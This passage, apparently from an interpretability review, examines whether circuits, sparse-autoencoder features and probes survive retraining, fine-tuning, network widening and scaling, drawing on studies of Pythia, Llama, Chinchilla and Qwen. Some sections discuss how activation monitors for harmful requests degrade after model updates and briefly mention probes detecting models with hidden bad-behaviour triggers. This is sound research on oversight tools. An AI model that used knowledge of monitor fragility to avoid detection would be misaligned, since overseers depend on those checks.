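The arithmetic results are still rather limited evidence about language models. If Huh and colleagues are right that extra tasks rule out alternative solutions, networks trained only to add should differ from one another more than language models do. But the results do show that networks can learn different algorithms even when they train on identical data and perform well.

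### When the instrument changes and the network does not

The comparisons so far have been between different networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) instead compares SAEs trained on the same network from different random seeds. If an SAE's dictionary lists the features a network uses, as researchers often assume, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features. But SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

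Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the most active features varied more than an older kind that penalises total activity, even when both used equally few features per input. They recommend treating an SAE's features as one useful way to break down the activations, not as a complete list of what the model really uses.

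This experiment tests the stability of SAEs. It used only one network, so it cannot show whether retrained networks differ, but it does affect how to interpret comparisons between networks. If a researcher trains one SAE on an old network and another on its replacement, and 30% of the features match, that result alone does not show that retraining replaced most of the network's features. Paulo and Belrose got the same figure without retraining the network.

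One can correct for this by first training two SAEs with different seeds on the old network. If they share 30% of their features, and SAEs from the old and new networks share 28%, the comparison gives little reason to think the network has changed. If the second figure is 10%, it probably has. Gröger and colleagues used shuffled data to find the score that unrelated networks would get, whereas this check finds the score of a network compared with itself. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because a method that misses 70% of the matches in an unchanged network could also miss a real change.

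Although many features vary between seeds, they may matter less than the stable ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare details of the text's surface form.

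Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features are often different descriptions of the same underlying structure. The circle in a modular addition network shows how this can happen. Describing the circle takes two directions, but any two non-parallel directions in its plane will do. One SAE might learn directions at 0° and 90°, and another 45° and 135°. Each direction in the first SAE is then 45° away from the nearest one in the second, so a search for matching features might find none. Comparing the planes would show that both SAEs represent the same circle.

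## Networks whose existing weights are trained further or enlarged

After further training, attention head 9.6 is still head 9.6, so researchers can check directly whether it still does the same job.

### What further training can do to a mechanism

Fine-tuning trains a finished network further, usually on a narrower set of examples, and adjusts its weights to lower the loss on those examples. A mechanism that doesn't affect this loss may stay as it was, although changes to weights it shares with other mechanisms can disturb it. A mechanism that already helps will probably get stronger, because strengthening it lowers the loss immediately, while a new mechanism has to develop from almost nothing.

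Training can also reroute a mechanism, so that other components carry out the same steps, or replace it with a different procedure. The network's answers may look the same in all these cases. Two tests of its components help to distinguish them:

| Effect of training | Old circuit, run alone in the new network | Fresh search of the new network |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | Works as well as before | Finds the same components |
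| Strengthened | Works better than before | Finds the same components, perhaps with helpers |
| Rerouted | Usually works badly | Finds other components that carry out the same steps |
| Replaced | Usually works badly | Finds different steps |

An old circuit can still work by itself even if the network no longer depends on it. In the four-neuron network described earlier, neurons 1 and 2 give the right answers by themselves, but removing both changes no answers. So one should also remove the old circuit from the new network and see how its outputs change.

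Researchers can take a probe trained on the old network's activations and apply it unchanged to the new network (a frozen probe), or train a probe on the new network's activations (a refitted probe). If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one works, the new network still contains the information but represents it differently.

### The same circuit after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, applied the circuit tests to Llama-7B, a 2023 language model. The task was to complete texts that described the contents of seven boxes. A shortened example is "The apple is in Box F, the book is in Box Q. Box F contains the". The researchers compared the model with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna had been trained on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic. Goat was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and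 trains a small addition to them, while FLoat's training changed the original weights directly.

They traced effects back from the output of Llama-7B and found a circuit of 72 attention heads. Some heads gather information around the earlier mention of the box. Others use it to compute the position of the correct object, and a third group carries that position to the end of the text. The last group attends to the object at that position and copies it. When the researchers copied the position heads' activations from one text into another, the model tended to name the object at the position that was correct in the first text.

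They then ran the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the activations of all other heads with their averages:

| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. In the two arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had strengthened it, but it did not account for all of the improvement. A fresh search found circuits of 175 heads in both models, which included nearly all the old heads and many new ones that did the same jobs. The original circuit was therefore still a good guide to the method, but it lacked more than half the heads now involved.

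Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same text. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama-7B to the arithmetic models' accuracy. This probably would not have worked if fine-tuning had substantially changed how those heads encode their output.

The study covered one task and three fine-tuned versions of one model. The task also closely resembles code, since the text supplies every object and box. Refusal was less stable in later work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a 2026 finding by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem that the way a model computes refusals depends on how developers train it after pretraining, and that some methods produce a distinct refusal mechanism. Perhaps fine-tuning on arithmetic did not need to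 change how the model tracks boxes, whereas safety training is meant to change when it refuses.

### Old SAEs on fine-tuned models

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested whether SAEs still work after fine-tuning by applying SAEs trained on base models, which have had only their initial training, to the corresponding chat models. Tsatsos reports that on Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. On Gemma-2b, the base model's SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

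Another group repeated the test with a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a version of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on Python code. They ran about 256,000 tokens from each SAE's original training data through the models:

| Measure | Mistral-7B: base | Mistral-7B: mathematics | Gemma-2b: base | Gemma-2b: Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss added by using the SAE's reconstruction | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
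| Variance explained | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
| Features active per token | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Features that were never active | 0.76% | 0.64% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

An added loss of 0.16 means the probability of the correct token falls by about 15% on average, and an added loss of 4.21 means it falls by more than 98%. Variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always gives the average activations. The value of −10.27 on the Python model means the SAE's squared error was about 11 times that of always giving the average.

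The researchers also checked whether individual features were active on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral-7B and 0.39 for Gemma-2b. About 10% of the sampled Gemma features had a correlation above 0.8, so a few may have kept their meaning even though the SAE as a whole failed.

The average cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, was 0.96 for Mistral-7B and 0.67 for Gemma-2b, which was some warning of the failure on Gemma. The Python training can't fully explain that failure, because it started from Gemma's chat model, on which Kissane and colleagues had already seen the base SAE fail. The group tested only one layer of each model.

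More recent results fall between these extremes. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 base models reconstructed chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. The old features were still relevant but activated in different patterns. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, which matches images with captions, changed both the directions that make up the representation and how active the features were.

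This difference matters for anyone who uses one SAE to follow a model through training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proposes doing this during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making its rewarded answers more likely. It measures each feature's drift as the change in its average activation. If the average falls, the model may be using the feature less, or it may now represent the same property along a direction that the old SAE detects poorly. Checking the SAE's reconstruction error at each checkpoint would help distinguish these two cases.

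### Predicting a mechanism before training it

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to predict from a model's weights before fine-tuning which components would matter afterwards, so that they could choose which weights to train. A model that can't yet do a task may not contain the mechanism it will eventually use.

Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each component's effect on the task in the original model. The estimate multiplies the difference in the component's activations between a normal and an altered input by the gradient, which shows how much a small change in activation would affect the output.
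2. Fine-tune the model very slightly, with 1% of the training data and 1% of the usual learning rate. This shows the direction in which the weights start to move.
3. Assume the weights will keep moving in that direction, and extrapolate each component's effect to a point K times further away.

The formula for the last step is

predicted effect = E + ½ × (S₀ + S_K) × K × Δ,

where E is the current effect, Δ is the small movement of the weights, and S₀ and S_K are the rates at which the effect changes at the start and at the extrapolated point. For example, suppose a component has an effect of 0.1 now and Δ is one unit. If the effect is growing by 0.02 per unit at the start and 0.04 per unit ten units away, the predicted effect is 0.1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.4. In practice, the method averages the predictions for ten values of K.

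Chen and colleagues checked the predictions against a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on four tasks. The method identified only 28% to 36% of the fine-tuned model's 50 most important components, but a list based on the original model identified fewer still, 18% to 24%. On IOI, the method identified 16 components, compared with 10 for the list.

It worked better for choosing which weights to train. When the researchers trained only the 20% of individual weights that it ranked highest, the model got 98.8% of arithmetic questions right, compared with 55.8% when they chose the weights from the original model. But training all the weights gave only 15.7%, so these scores may depend heavily on the training settings. Tests on LLaMA-2-13B and Qwen3-30B measured accuracy after training, not whether the predicted components were right.

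The predictions also relied on some information about the outcome, because the researchers found a suitable range for K by comparing predictions with the fully fine-tuned model. They later trained a small network to choose K, but its training used the same comparison. Every task had a single-token answer. The researchers claim to be the first to predict "future interpretability states", though *SAE as a Crystal Ball* had already tried to predict which SAE features fine-tuning would shift.

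The low overlap for IOI seems hard to reconcile with the entity-tracking result. Mistral-7B was already fairly good at IOI, yet only a fifth of the top 50 components in the fine-tuned model had been in the top 50 before. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the task itself, whereas Llama-7B was fine-tuned on other data. The tests also measure different things. The ten highest-ranked components had almost 90% of the total estimated effect, so small changes could reshuffle the other 40 without changing the mechanism much. It would be useful to measure the overlap between two copies of the model fine-tuned with different seeds, since we can't expect any prediction to match one run much better than another run does.

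### How long a probe lasts

A probe can work on a fine-tuned model even if the model's activations have changed considerably. Tsatsos trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The training prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words alone did not identify a harmful request. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger reasoning model R1.

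The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The base models' scores were between 0.88 and 0.93, and moving to a successor changed them by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, the change was −0.015 to +0.053. Yet the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotated by 17° to 35°.

Geometry helps to explain this. A probe reads only one direction, so it ignores changes at right angles to that direction. If the two kinds of prompt form equally round clouds and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ, a frozen probe retains cos θ of the separation, which is 87% at 30°. On the distilled models, the probes retained 88% to 98%, slightly more than the 82% to 86% the formula predicted.

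AUC doesn't depend on the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, so it can hide a practical problem. At their original thresholds, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled ones. An operator would have had to adjust the threshold even though the probes ranked requests about as well as before.

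Other probes have failed after much smaller updates. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found that frozen probes mostly survived quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, but often failed after LoRA-style fine-tuning. Refitting the probes usually restored them, so the information was still present in the activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in two Qwen2.5 models after a small amount of training on refusals.

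The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will survive it. The probes in Tsatsos worked on chat models, which also learn to refuse, so refusal training doesn't necessarily disrupt a probe for harmful requests. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes refitted to 30 versions of a model, each fine-tuned to play a different persona, had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe, a rotation of only about 14°.

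Results after reinforcement learning also vary. Tsatsos tried some reinforcement-learning checkpoints but left them out of the main test because they had barely changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 to the base model. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, saw a clear decline in probe accuracy in a model trained to write code. Their prompts listed several names with a task for each, then asked for one person's task. Over a single training run, the accuracy of a frozen probe for the right task fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Refitting the probe raised accuracy to 79.2%, recovering about half the loss. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure whether a direction found before reinforcement learning is still valid rather than assume it is.

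Some probes keep working through much of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would succeed at a task. A probe fitted to Apertus-8B after 400,000 steps still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. A more flexible probe that used LoRA did worse on later checkpoints of another model. In one comparison, its score fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

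A shared base model may make this possible. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with hidden triggers for bad behaviour. Directions that detected the behaviour worked on other models trained from the same base, but not on models with a different base.

It's less clear how long steering directions keep working. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model does. Ravulapalli and Chadha could still improve a model's answers by steering it after further training, but they chose the layer and direction again for each checkpoint. A frozen steering direction might be less reliable than a frozen probe. If the relevant direction has rotated by 30°, a push of size 1 along the old one moves the activations by 0.87 along the new one and by 0.5 at right angles to it. Changes at right angles to a probe's direction don't affect its output, but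 when steering introduces such changes, they might affect something else in the model.

### Enlarging a trained network

In all these tests of fine-tuning, the network stayed roughly the same size. A developer can also enlarge a trained network without changing its output, then continue training. One way to widen a layer is to copy a neuron along with its incoming weights, then halve the outgoing weights of both the original and the copy. If the original neuron outputs h and has an outgoing weight v, it contributes vh to the next layer. After the change, the two neurons together contribute ½vh + ½vh = vh.

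In the four-neuron network, which checks whether two inputs differ, neuron 4 has an outgoing weight of −1. Suppose neuron 5 is a copy of it, and both now have a weight of −0.5. For the input 1, 1, both output 1, so the final score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as before. Most claims about the old network carry over exactly, but some need rewording:

| Claim about the old network | After copying neuron 4 |
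|---|---|
| It gives the right answer to all four inputs | Still true |
| Neuron 4 is active only for the input 1, 1 | True of both copies |
| Removing neuron 4 raises the score for 1, 1 by 1 | One copy raises it by 0.5, both together by 1 |
| Neurons 3 and 4 are a sufficient circuit | True only if neuron 5 is included |

Any proof about the network's outputs still holds, and any probe on a later layer still works, because the later layers' activations are identical. Ablation results are less likely to hold. With five copies of neuron 4, each with a weight of −0.2, removing one raises the score for 1, 1 to only 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so the answer is still right. Someone who removed the copies one at a time would conclude that none was essential.

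Widening the running list of activations that all layers share is harder, because most transformers rescale this list by its overall size before a layer uses it, and copying only some of its entries changes that size. Adding layers is easier, because a new layer has no effect if its output weights are zero, but it changes the relative positions of the existing layers. If a developer added 12 such layers to the end of GPT-2 small, the name mover head 9.9 would still be in the tenth layer, but that layer would be five twelfths of the way up instead of five sixths.

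All these equivalences hold only until training resumes. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 1, has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, and training pushes its contribution upwards. With plain gradient descent, each weight changes by the learning rate times its influence on the contribution. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step has these effects:

| | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Total contribution |
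|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron, before | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Original neuron, after | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.52 |
| Two copies, before | 2 each | 0.5 each | 2 |
| Two copies, after | 2.05 each | 0.7 each | 2.87 |

After a single training step on the same example, the enlarged network computes something different from the original. The copied neurons are still identical, though, and stay identical as long as they receive the same updates. They therefore work like a single neuron, and the network gains little from the extra width. To use that width, the developer has to make the copies receive different updates, for example by adding a little noise or giving them outgoing weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.5 each.

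After that, the copies can develop different functions. If the original neuron detected the eyes of emoticons, one copy might specialise in ";)" and the other in ":(", and the old description would be too broad for either. Alternatively, one copy might keep detecting eyes while the other learned something unrelated.

Enlarging a network gives researchers an unusually good starting point for studying how further training changes it. The old and new networks compute exactly the same outputs at first, so any later difference in behaviour must come from the training that follows. If the developer saves checkpoints, researchers can track both copies of a duplicated neuron and ablate them separately and together to see when they stop performing the same function.

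## Comparisons of small and large models

A larger model trained from scratch gives researchers a different starting point from an enlarged one. They need to know whether the larger model is harder to explain and whether their explanation of the smaller one still holds. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because a large model might be easy to explain but work differently from the small one, or it might use the same method but spread it over so many attention heads that nobody can find it.

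### Two expectations about size

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes a curve that Olah uses to suggest that interpretability falls, rises and then falls again as models get stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression, for example, only multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. The concepts then become clearer until models reach roughly human performance. Beyond that point, the concepts may still be clear-cut but alien to people, which makes the models harder to interpret again.

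If this is right, an explanation of a model in the middle of the dip would probably not recur after retraining into a stronger model, because it would describe confused concepts that the stronger model no longer needs.

In a comment on the post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, Olah wrote that he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, based on informal observations of image classifiers. A classifier of handwritten digits was easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Large convolutional networks were perhaps slightly easier than that. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, was noticeably easier still, and its successor InceptionV1 was easier again. Olah listed several possible reasons besides confused concepts. The weaker models might have overfitted their smaller datasets, the stronger ones might have had less superposition,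 or the pattern might be peculiar to vision.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the curve applies to language models. In an exchange quoted in the same post, he pointed out that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, but one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. A commenter suggested that the two patterns might be consistent if the curve showed the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain, rather than the share. People might explain nearly everything a tiny transformer does and only a few per cent of what a large one does, but that few per cent could still be the larger amount.

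The opposing view is that size alone makes analysis harder. Larger models should have more redundancy and spread each computation over more components, so ablating one component should reveal less. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small already cause this problem on a small scale. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) calls this view the standard assumption in the field but disputes it.

### Human tests on vision models

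Olah's impressions came from looking at individual units of vision models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested such impressions on a large scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine image classifiers with 6.8 million to 89 million weights. They chose 84 units at random from each, where a unit is usually one output channel of a layer.

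Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little, then decided which of two new images activated it more. Someone who understood what the unit responded to should choose correctly, while guessing would be right half the time. The researchers collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models when the examples were real photographs. Their accuracy was no higher for larger models, or for models trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. It was somewhat lower for two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, although most differences between models were not statistically significant.

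GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so this study starts where Olah's list of image models ends. It cannot show whether InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, but it suggests that any such improvement did not continue. The curve could still be right if all nine models are near its peak, but nobody has defined a model's "strength" precisely enough to check.

The score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units' ordinary behaviour, because the test used the two images that activated the unit most and least in the entire dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile, and accuracy dropped sharply. When the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible, participants did little better than guessing.

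Averages may also have hidden some changes. In the two models trained on 400 million images, units in later layers were easier to understand than units in earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in models with the same architectures but less training data.

The study's biggest limitation is that it tested only individual units. If a network represents a feature as a direction across many units, people might find every unit confusing even though the feature is clear. A larger model could therefore have clearer features without having clearer units. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes features correspond to individual units, but point out that participants would have done no better than chance if that assumption were entirely wrong.

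### The same procedure in Pythia models of different sizes

Whether people find units easy to understand does not show whether a small model's mechanism recurs in a larger one. The most systematic early test of this was by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at checkpoints throughout training on 300 billion tokens. They used four tasks:

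| Task | Example | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Gendered pronouns | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

An automated method estimated how much each connection between components mattered, then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

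Tigges and colleagues also worked out what the components did in IOI. They started with Pythia-160M and found much the same three steps as in GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, directing attention away from it and copying the other name. In the last step, copy-suppression heads also lower the probability of a name the model is already likely to predict.

They then checked whether the other models, up to 2.8 billion weights, used the same steps. For each step, they calculated the share of the total effect that came from heads of the expected type. The name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for over 70% of the direct effect on the answer, and the expected heads generally accounted for over half at the earlier steps. These shares stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed. The 70-million-weight model never learned the task.

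This is good evidence that the main procedure recurs, though the test was fairly lenient. Almost half of the effect came from heads that the researchers had not classified. They also counted a head that contributed to the answer as a name mover if it scored above 10% on the copying test, whereas GPT-2 small's three main name movers score above 95%.

The heads that carried out the steps were much less stable than the steps. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task remained stable. A monitor attached to head 4.6 would therefore have stopped working without a drop in performance to reveal it. Circuits in the larger models kept more of their components between checkpoints, but even they sometimes changed late in training.

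Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. The 0.6 correlation is weak evidence by itself because only a handful of model sizes were tested. According to Tigges and colleagues, the additional heads mostly did the same jobs as the others instead of more specialised ones. Large models may therefore spread the work across more components, as the opposing view holds, even though a description of the procedure still applies to them.

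### How GPT-2 differs

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, but their IOI circuits differ in a way that the description of three steps leaves out:

| Type of head | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Larger Pythia models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Raise the right name | Raise the right name | Raise the right name |
| Copy-suppression heads | Lower the right name | Lower the wrong name | Lower the wrong name |
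| Duplicate-token heads | In the circuit | Not in the circuit | In the circuit |

In both families, copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is already about to predict, and make those words less likely. In GPT-2 small, they suppress "Mary", the correct name, which makes the answer worse. In Pythia, both names are already likely by the time these heads act. The heads mainly suppress "John", because it has appeared more often, and this makes the answer better.

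Without these heads, Pythia's preference for "Mary" would be weaker. Someone who had studied only GPT-2 small would expect it to be stronger, even though they would be right about what each head does.

This difference can't be due to size, because the two models are about equally large. Yet these heads play the same role in all the Pythia models analysed, even though the largest has over 17 times as many weights as Pythia-160M. The Pythia models were all trained on the same data and have much the same design, which may explain why their circuits are so alike better than the task itself does. Tigges and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether their results extend beyond Pythia.

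### A skill that the small models lacked

No amount of work on small models could have explained the behaviour that Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. The model answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the right option. Its smaller relatives could not do this:

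| Model | Accuracy when giving the letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion weights | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion weights | 68% | 65% |

Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The 7-billion-weight model had learned some of the answers but could not match them to their letters. The researchers also made an artificial test that required no factual knowledge, and again only the largest model did better than chance. They suspect that the small models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is difficult for networks of that size.

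The researchers measured how much each of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers directly raised the score of the right letter. Just 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied these components' activations from one question to another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. The existing tools therefore worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small.

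An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position, then copies information, called a value, from the positions whose keys match best. In Chinchilla, one group of heads seems to gather information about the right option from its text. A second group, the "correct letter" heads, uses this information in its queries to find the matching letter and copy it into the answer.

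The heads that Chinchilla used to choose a letter in multiple-choice questions attended to the letters themselves. This rules out the mechanism that induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier word, would suggest. In that mechanism, the model would attach each letter to the text that follows it, then look up the text of the right option and read off its letter.

The researchers then tried to find out what information the queries and keys contained. Three directions turned out to be enough to distinguish the letters without loss of performance, although each head has 128 dimensions available. They guessed that these directions meant "first item in a list", "second item in a list", and so on. To test this, they changed the questions:

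- Replacing the line breaks between options with full stops or semicolons made little difference, and neither did removing the introduction.
- Replacing A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P made the explanation much less accurate. The three directions recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- Replacing the letters with numbers made Chinchilla itself bad at the task, and the correct letter heads apparently contributed nothing.

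The heads partly represent an item's place in a list, but they also represent something specific to A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program describing the heads, but warned that names in it such as "item number" were only approximately right. The program would not reliably predict what happens if someone labels the options 1, 2, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when they measured every route to the answer.

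This study had no smaller model with the same skill for comparison, so it can't show that size caused the gaps in understanding, or that large models are easy to map but hard to understand. Researchers might have found the same messy mixture in a small model trained on plenty of multiple-choice questions.

### Does the design of attention matter more than size?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, a preprint from May 2026, Venkatesh argues that the design of attention predicts the ease of finding a circuit better than the number of weights does. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention to save memory. Each head has its own queries, but six or seven heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head.

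Venkatesh compared three models from each family. He removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many he had to remove before the model lost 80% of its performance. The tasks were IOI, repeating a pattern in random tokens (a test of induction heads), and completing facts such as the capital of France. He ran the facts task twice, once with all the facts each model knew and once with only those that every model in its family knew.

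| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knew | Facts the family shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

If these counts can be taken at face value, many modern models may be easier to analyse than older ones, because grouped-query attention and similar designs are now common. Venkatesh also found that the most important head in each Qwen model was the same for both sets of facts, but differed between them in the two larger Pythia models. He suggests that this would make a monitor based on a Qwen circuit more consistent.

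However, one ablation removes much more of a Qwen model than of a Pythia model. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 in total. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers with two key-value heads each, or 56 in total, and removing one disrupts half of the attention in its layer. Assuming that each ablation removed a different key-value head, the counts look quite different as shares:

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
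|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 of 384 (0.5%) | 1 of 56 (1.8%) |
| Induction | 22 of 384 (5.7%) | 6 of 56 (10.7%) |
| Shared facts | 50 of 384 (13%) | 1 of 56 (1.8%) |

By this measure, Qwen's circuits are more concentrated than Pythia's only for facts. The same is true of the largest models in the two families. Shares are also an imperfect comparison. Removing Pythia heads in groups of six, or Qwen query heads one at a time, would be fairer.

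The result for facts is hard to interpret because the critical head in the two larger Qwen models is in layer 0, the first layer, for both facts and IOI. Every later layer depends on the first one's output, so removing half of that layer's attention might damage almost anything the model does. If so, the head would not belong to a circuit for facts or names in any useful sense. It would also be the most important head for both easy and hard facts, which would explain the stability that Venkatesh found.

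As a control for IOI, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. This shows only that some heads matter less than the one in layer 0. A better control would be to remove the layer 0 head and measure the effect on ordinary text or unrelated tasks. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing that head reversed the model's preference for "Mary" to a strong preference for "John". This could be because the head has a specific role in IOI, or because a badly damaged model favours "John" simply because that name appears twice.

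Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. In the test of facts, Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions, so the prompts could also account for some of the difference. He proposes training matched models with and without grouped-query attention, which would be a much better test.

The results for the smallest Qwen model are also inconsistent. Venkatesh writes that factual recall goes through a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and that the smaller model needs eight ablations, but his table and another sentence in the same passage give one ablation for all three models. If the correct number is one, the number of heads does not change, although the most important head moves from layer 4 to layer 0. Even if it is eight, three separately trained models are too few to distinguish a sudden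 transition from a gradual change or from chance differences between training runs.

Within Pythia, the ablation counts for IOI and facts do not rise steadily with size, which is some evidence against the assumption that larger models are always harder to break. This is compatible with the growing circuits that Tigges and colleagues found, because they counted the components needed to keep a task working, whereas Venkatesh counted the removals needed to break it. A model can have a large circuit and a low ablation count if, for example, ten heads each carry out one essential step, since the circuit has to include all ten but removing any one breaks the task. If all ten heads do the same job instead, keeping one may be enough, but breaking the task could require removing them all.

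The comparison also depends on the test, because a small model that fails on one set of inputs doesn't necessarily lack the mechanism. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, because the model did worse than chance on his random sequences. But in his own measurements, the model's strongest head put about 67% of its attention on the right token, and Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads contribute to the model's IOI circuit.

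### Circuits in newer models

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, measured circuits in two newer models with more than 7 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Sun ranked each connection by an estimate of how much removing it would affect the model's performance on the task, rather than deciding whether it belongs to a circuit. If two versions of a task produce similar rankings, the model probably uses much the same components for both.

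The two models judged whether statements about sport were plausible, such as the claim that Santi Cazorla, a footballer, had scored a touchdown. Sun divided the statements into five random groups and found that the rankings became more alike across groups when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. This shows that researchers can measure circuits in models of this size. But Sun did not work out what the components did, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether an explanation from a smaller model would apply.

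The number of weights in a model is only a rough guide to how many connections between components must be searched. By Sun's count, Llama-3.1-8B has over 1.5 million connections, while the slightly larger Gemma-2-9B has about half as many.

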